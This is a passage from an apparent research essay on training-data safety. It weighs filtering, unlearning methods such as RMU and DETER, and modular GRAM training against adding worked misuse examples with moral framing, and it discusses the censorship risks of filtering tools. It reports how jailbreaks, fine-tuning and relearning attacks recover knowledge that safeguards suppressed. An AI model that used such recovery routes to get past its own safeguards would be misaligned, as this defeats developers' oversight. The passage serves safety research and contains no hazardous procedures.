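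A developer could avoid the deletions by filtering the corpus before attaching the examples. This would preserve the neutral pages, but it would put back hazardous knowledge the developer had just removed. It would also protect the pages only in that developer's corpus. If other developers reused the text, their filters might delete the pages, and a useful reference work could disappear from the training data of many models because someone had added a moral lesson to it.

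A token filter would remove only the hazardous words and keep the rest of the page. If it worked well, it would remove the steps and leave the neutral explanation and any moral framing that didn't mention the method. The result would resemble the warning or victim version with gaps in the text, and the developer could have written one of those versions from the start.

The conflict matters less if developers treat different subjects differently. They are unlikely to filter out text about caller ID, because the service is ordinary and the fraud is well known, so the proposal could still apply there. In weapons biology, developers already filter, and misuse examples would undo part of their work. Premise 6 looks false for subjects like this, because filtering directly limits what the model can do, and a filtered model can still learn to refuse questions about the missing subject. Filtering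 is not a serious alternative for fraud and much of hacking, because it would either remove too much useful text or leave most of the ability intact.

### The same tools in a censor's hands

The filtering methods that remove weapons biology from training text could also be used to remove a massacre from a model's knowledge of history. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that methods for making AI safe are dual-use, and that governments and companies already use them to control information. They count a use as misuse when it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge what those actors do.

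Their evidence on filtering comes mainly from China. Citing the Financial Times, they describe AI companies that remove "problematic" information from training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords, much as safety researchers compile lists of hazardous terms. Western models have also shown signs of censorship when prompted in simplified Chinese, apparently because the text available in that script has already passed through state controls. The models' developers may not know that anything is missing.

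Filtering is the most expensive method that Ball and Hackemann examine, since a censor has to control the training pipeline and pay to train the model. It is also the most thorough. If a company trains a model to refuse questions about a protest, a determined user may still get an answer with a jailbreak, which some people defend as a kind of insurance for free speech. But a jailbreak can't recover what the model never learned. This makes filtering attractive for keeping weapons knowledge out of a model, but more troubling when a censor uses it.

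The usual reply is that censors don't depend on safety research. Governments can ban foreign models, as China has done, and they had keyword lists long before language models existed. In liberal democracies, courts and constitutions limit what a state can order a company to remove. Ball and Hackemann accept part of this reply, but they note that many countries lack such laws, and that in the United States free speech protections may even shield a company that slants its own model. They want safety research to continue, because they think models without safeguards would do serious harm, but they ask for independent audits, public tests for missing information and enough competition that users can choose another model.

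That is a sensible answer for filters aimed at weapons, provided that developers say what they remove. Outsiders could check a filter against a short, published list of subjects, such as methods for making particular pathogens more dangerous. The present secrecy makes it hard to tell a narrow safety filter from a broad political one. A full list of the deleted documents would be easier to audit, but it would also show an attacker where to find the missing text, so some of the checking would have to be private.

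Ball and Hackemann are concerned with manipulation as well as censorship, so keeping the text and adding moral framing does not necessarily avoid the problem, even though it deletes nothing. A government could attach its own moral lesson to every account of a protest as easily as a developer could attach one to an explanation of caller ID. Ball and Hackemann mention that the Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper has already built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Readers of a model's answers might find such a slant harder to notice than missing information.

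## Removing or isolating knowledge the model has met

Filtering out a worked misuse example before training also removes anything the model could have learned from it. The evidence so far is against the alternative of including such examples for their moral value and removing the hazardous knowledge from the trained model later. Methods that change a finished model mostly hide its knowledge, and someone who has the model's parameters can usually recover it. Two newer methods that act during pretraining do better, but they would probably remove much of the moral lesson along with the hazardous steps. No published study appears to have measured whether such a lesson survives.

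### How RMU makes a model forget

Unlearning usually starts from a forget set, which is text covering what the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, which is text representing everything the model should keep. The best-known method for hazardous subjects is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU along with the test of hazardous knowledge that *Deep Ignorance* later used.

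The final version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, covering knowledge close to a hazard, such as a component of an attack or the research that would precede one. Experts removed the questions they considered sensitive, and the researchers kept 122 of the removed biology questions private. Models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, so a low public score is a reasonable sign that a model also lacks the more dangerous knowledge. A high score is less informative, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them.

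RMU changes how a model represents hazardous text internally. It trains the model to reduce

L = mean ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over forget tokens + α × mean ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain tokens,

where h(t) is the activation at one chosen layer for token t, and h₀(t) is the same activation in the original model. The vector u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets the weight of the second term. On hazardous text, the activations become large and meaningless, so later layers can't make use of them. On ordinary text, they stay close to the original. RMU updates only three layers and leaves the others as they were.

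The table gives accuracy before and after RMU. Guessing would earn 25%.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The general average doesn't show the loss in neighbouring subjects. Zephyr-7B kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues also collected harmless biology and security texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles, because text close to the hazard tended to reteach what the model was supposed to forget. They didn't try to unlearn the chemistry because they were unsure the gain in safety would be worth the loss of ability.

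### Hidden or gone

The first checks were encouraging. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of RMU models did little better than chance at finding the right answers. An automated attack got the original Yi-34B to answer within 50 steps, but it got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sets a stricter standard. For example, unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if the resulting parameters would have been the same had the true year been 1949. Formally, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of parameters after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

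Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the researchers approximated it. They collected facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and made an 8-billion-parameter model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. Since the retraining didn't teach the 157 facts, any that came back must still have been in the parameters. With all three unlearning methods, including RMU, the model reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model had after the same retraining.

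That ratio includes lucky guesses, so it slightly overstates the recovery. If the original model scored 70% on a test where guessing would score 25%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that about 81% of the knowledge had returned, after correcting for guessing.

When the researchers taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them, two of the three methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. Facts from pretraining were much harder to remove, which bears on when to add misuse examples, since the proposal would add them during pretraining. However, the fine-tuning result comes from a single set of invented facts, and RMU failed on those as well.

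In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried several kinds of attack on models that had unlearned hazardous biology and recovered most of the lost accuracy. In the worst case, an RMU model returned to its original score. Further training on a little unrelated text also undid much of the unlearning, so a customer adapting the model for honest work could undo it by accident. The researchers also trained a comparison model to refuse the same questions, and it was about as easy to break.

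Like filtering, unlearning is meant to make a model less useful to someone who has bypassed its refusals. But on this evidence, it works more like refusal training, mainly changing what the model will or can produce under normal use.

Newer methods have improved on RMU but have not solved the problem. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the fragility to existing methods mainly altering the dominant components of a model's representations, changes that further training easily reverses. Its own method also alters minor components, where the changes largely survive retraining. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 on one version of a standard forgetting test, against 0.83 for the next best method, but it also becomes less effective when someone retrains the model on the forgotten text. According to *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), three other methods keep answers out of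 a model's output but leave them readable in its internal states. The July 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* still cites the finding by Łucki's group that unlearning mainly obscures knowledge.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that efficient unlearning methods that make only local changes can't reliably reproduce a model trained without the data, because the result depends on the model's training history. If so, a developer who includes misuse examples and plans to remove them later can't count on these methods to undo their effect fully.

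### What goes missing with the hazard

Unlearning can spoil answers to harmless questions that merely share a word with the forgotten topic. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), researchers asked a model unlearned with RMU ten harmless questions containing "Challenger", a word from the forgotten material. It produced gibberish for all ten. Models unlearned with two newer methods answered every question fluently, but one of those methods had left much of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

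*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example from medicine. "Is Botox an appropriate treatment for migraines?" is an ordinary medical question about a toxin that could also serve as a weapon, so it isn't clear whether an unlearned model should be able to answer it. The paper also found that when a prompt combined a harmless question with one on a forgotten topic, unlearned models gave much less information about the harmless question than when it was asked alone. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) found that the phrases most typical of the forgotten documents did the most damage, and that its own method reduced this damage.

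A moral lesson about a misuse is especially vulnerable to this kind of damage because it has to name the misuse. The story of the retired teacher mentions her bank, the false number on the display and the call, and an account of the fraudster's steps would mention them too. RMU's first term also covers every token of a document in the forget set. If a developer put the whole worked version there, RMU would scramble the model's processing of the condemnation as well as the steps. The developer could move the condemnation to the retain set, but retaining text that close to the hazard made RMU less effective.

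Even where unlearning succeeds, gibberish is worse than a refusal because it doesn't tell a curious student why the subject is dangerous or a fraud victim whom to contact. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) trains the model to give reasoned refusals instead. Another language model writes the refusals used for training, with instructions to explain each refusal and offer a constructive alternative. The unlearning step thus adds a form of moral framing, so the corpus doesn't need a worked misuse example to supply it.

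After unlearning, a model might look safe only because it no longer knows the steps, which makes it hard to check whether it kept the moral lesson. *SoSBench* (2025), a safety test covering six scientific fields, distinguishes harmless answers caused by ignorance from those caused by a decision not to help, and finds that most are the second kind. To test whether the lesson survived, researchers would have to ask the model to judge and explain cases of misuse, and to respond to requests it can still fulfil. Unlearning can also disturb moral behaviour elsewhere. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), removing refusals on one subject weakened them on unrelated ones.

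### Training against the removed text

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of the hazardous documents filtered from a corpus to teach the model, during pretraining, what not to predict. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus, and kept the top quarter of these for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the kept documents, lowering the probability of each token.

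To measure how well this lasts, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model pretrained on the unfiltered corpus. These are the results for models with 1.03 billion parameters.

| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | 0.10 million | 1.00× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.47× |
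| Token filtering alone | 0.23 million | 2.16× |
| Document filtering with DETER | 2.09 million | 20.36× |

The advantage was about threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with model size, while RMU stayed close to plain filtering at every size. General ability hardly changed. Ability in biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep, fell somewhat more than under document filtering alone but clearly less than under RMU.

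A twentyfold gain is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text, roughly the length of twenty books. Anyone able to fine-tune the model could train on that much text. Every model in the study reached the unfiltered model's level within the researchers' budget.

The figure for plain filtering is far below the roughly 300 million tokens that filtered models withstood in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens only until the model's average prediction of medical papers had recovered, and a model can probably improve a lot on that measure by picking up the vocabulary and style of such papers before it learns many facts. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model still scored below the filtered one after a longer attack, though by then it held up no better than the model with token filtering.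 The models in *DETER* were also much smaller, and the researchers pretrained each one only once, so nobody knows whether the twentyfold gain would hold for a large model and a hazardous subject.

When DETER applies a suppression step to a worked example that carries a moral lesson, it makes the model less likely to produce the condemnation as well as the misuse instructions. Filtering would only leave the condemnation out, whereas DETER would train the model against it. The same could happen to a victim's story that a classifier had wrongly labelled hazardous. Glarou and Jaggi warn of this problem with harmless text in general.

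Suppressing only selected tokens might preserve what the model learned from the condemnation. When the researchers tried this with medical words, it did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology but made the model easier to retrain. They measured prediction and exam performance but not moral judgement, so we can only guess how this trade-off would apply to a moral frame.

### Storing knowledge in modules

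Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, let the model learn the dual-use material but try to confine it to parts they can switch off. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds several small modules to each layer, one for every restricted subject. The output of the layer becomes

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the large core module, which is always on, and the other Eᵢ are the small ones. Each mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off.

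During pretraining, a label on each batch of text determines which parameters change. In the main experiment, text labelled as virology always updated the virology module and updated the shared parameters about half the time. Ordinary text always updated the shared parameters and sometimes also a randomly chosen module, so that the shared parameters learned to work with or without the modules. To remove virology from the finished model, the developer sets the virology module's mᵢ to 0.

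The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or private codebase. They compared GRAM with five separate models, each pretrained on a corpus filtered for a different combination of subjects. An 800-million-parameter GRAM model came close to matching all five in a single training run. When half of the text had no labels, GRAM removed knowledge more effectively than filtering did. With its modules off, the GRAM model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while filtering left a model as good as an ordinary one 85% of the way through. This is probably because a module that has started to specialise in virology also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

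GRAM also performed similarly to filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both methods, larger models fell further behind an unrestricted model on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on everything else. This comparison covered only the version that keeps virology, and the two largest sizes had one training run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology result was far from the trend, which the researchers attributed to their training settings.

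Roland and colleagues ran a modest test of recovery, fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, and GRAM resisted about as well as filtering. In an earlier experiment with children's stories, fine-tuning raised the removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 of an ordinary model's training progress under GRAM, from 0.78 to 0.87 under filtering, and from 0.84 to 0.98 under an unlearning method. The researchers describe their attacker as limited and expect that more text or computing power would recover some of the removed knowledge.

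GRAM treats all text under one label alike. If a virology page contained a worked misuse example and a condemnation, both would go mainly to the virology module, and switching it off would presumably weaken both. A developer could avoid this by labelling victims' stories as ordinary text and the steps as virology. The stories would then remain in the core, but with the module off, the model would be left with a lesson learned from something like the victim version. The study measured how well models predict text in each subject, so it can't show what happens to a moral lesson in either case. The researchers also haven't tested whether the separation survives post-training, when developers would normally strengthen such a lesson.

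### A fuller model for trusted users

Removable modules would let a company offer different abilities to different people. The public could use the core model, while approved virologists could use it with the virology module on. Four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run. Li and colleagues had proposed a simpler version, in which the public gets an unlearned model and approved researchers get the original. The company then has to run two separate models.

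Either way, the company has to check who its customers are and what they intend, a practice banks call "know your customer". These checks fail when an approved user has bad intentions or loses control of an account. A thief who copied all the parameters would have every module. The developer of an open-weight model could delete the hazardous modules before release, but trusted users would then need another way to get the version that includes them.

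This arrangement suits the proposal better than an unrestricted model, because only vetted specialists could get the steps. But it would give the moral examples to the model whose users are least likely to make requests it should refuse. The public model, which has to deal with disguised requests from strangers, would gain little from those examples. GRAM would also be hard to apply to caller ID fraud. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, and a phone engineer's knowledge of how numbers reach a display is nearly the same as a fraudster's.

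### Can the benefit outlast the steps?

The main reason to include the steps was that they might help a model recognise disguised requests, which complicates any plan to remove them later. If this ability depends on knowledge of what the whole project requires, removing that knowledge should also remove the benefit. A model that keeps the benefit may still retain enough of the outline to help someone rebuild the steps.

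Work by Orgad's group suggests that a model can recognise a harm without being able to produce it, so the difficulty isn't quite a contradiction. Their models still had the underlying knowledge, though. RMU also depends on some recognition, since the model has to react to hazardous text to scramble it. But the "Challenger" result suggests that this reaction can be as crude as a response to a single word.

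An experiment could show whether a useful ability to recognize misuse survives when the steps are removed from a model. Researchers would train one model on the worked version, remove the steps from it, and compare it with a model trained only on the victim version. They would test both with the same disguised requests and the same attempts at retraining. Training on the steps and then removing them would be worthwhile only if the first model caught more of the requests and was no easier to turn to misuse. Without such a result, the possibility of removal doesn't support premise 6, because a developer can use the victim version from the start and have no steps to remove.
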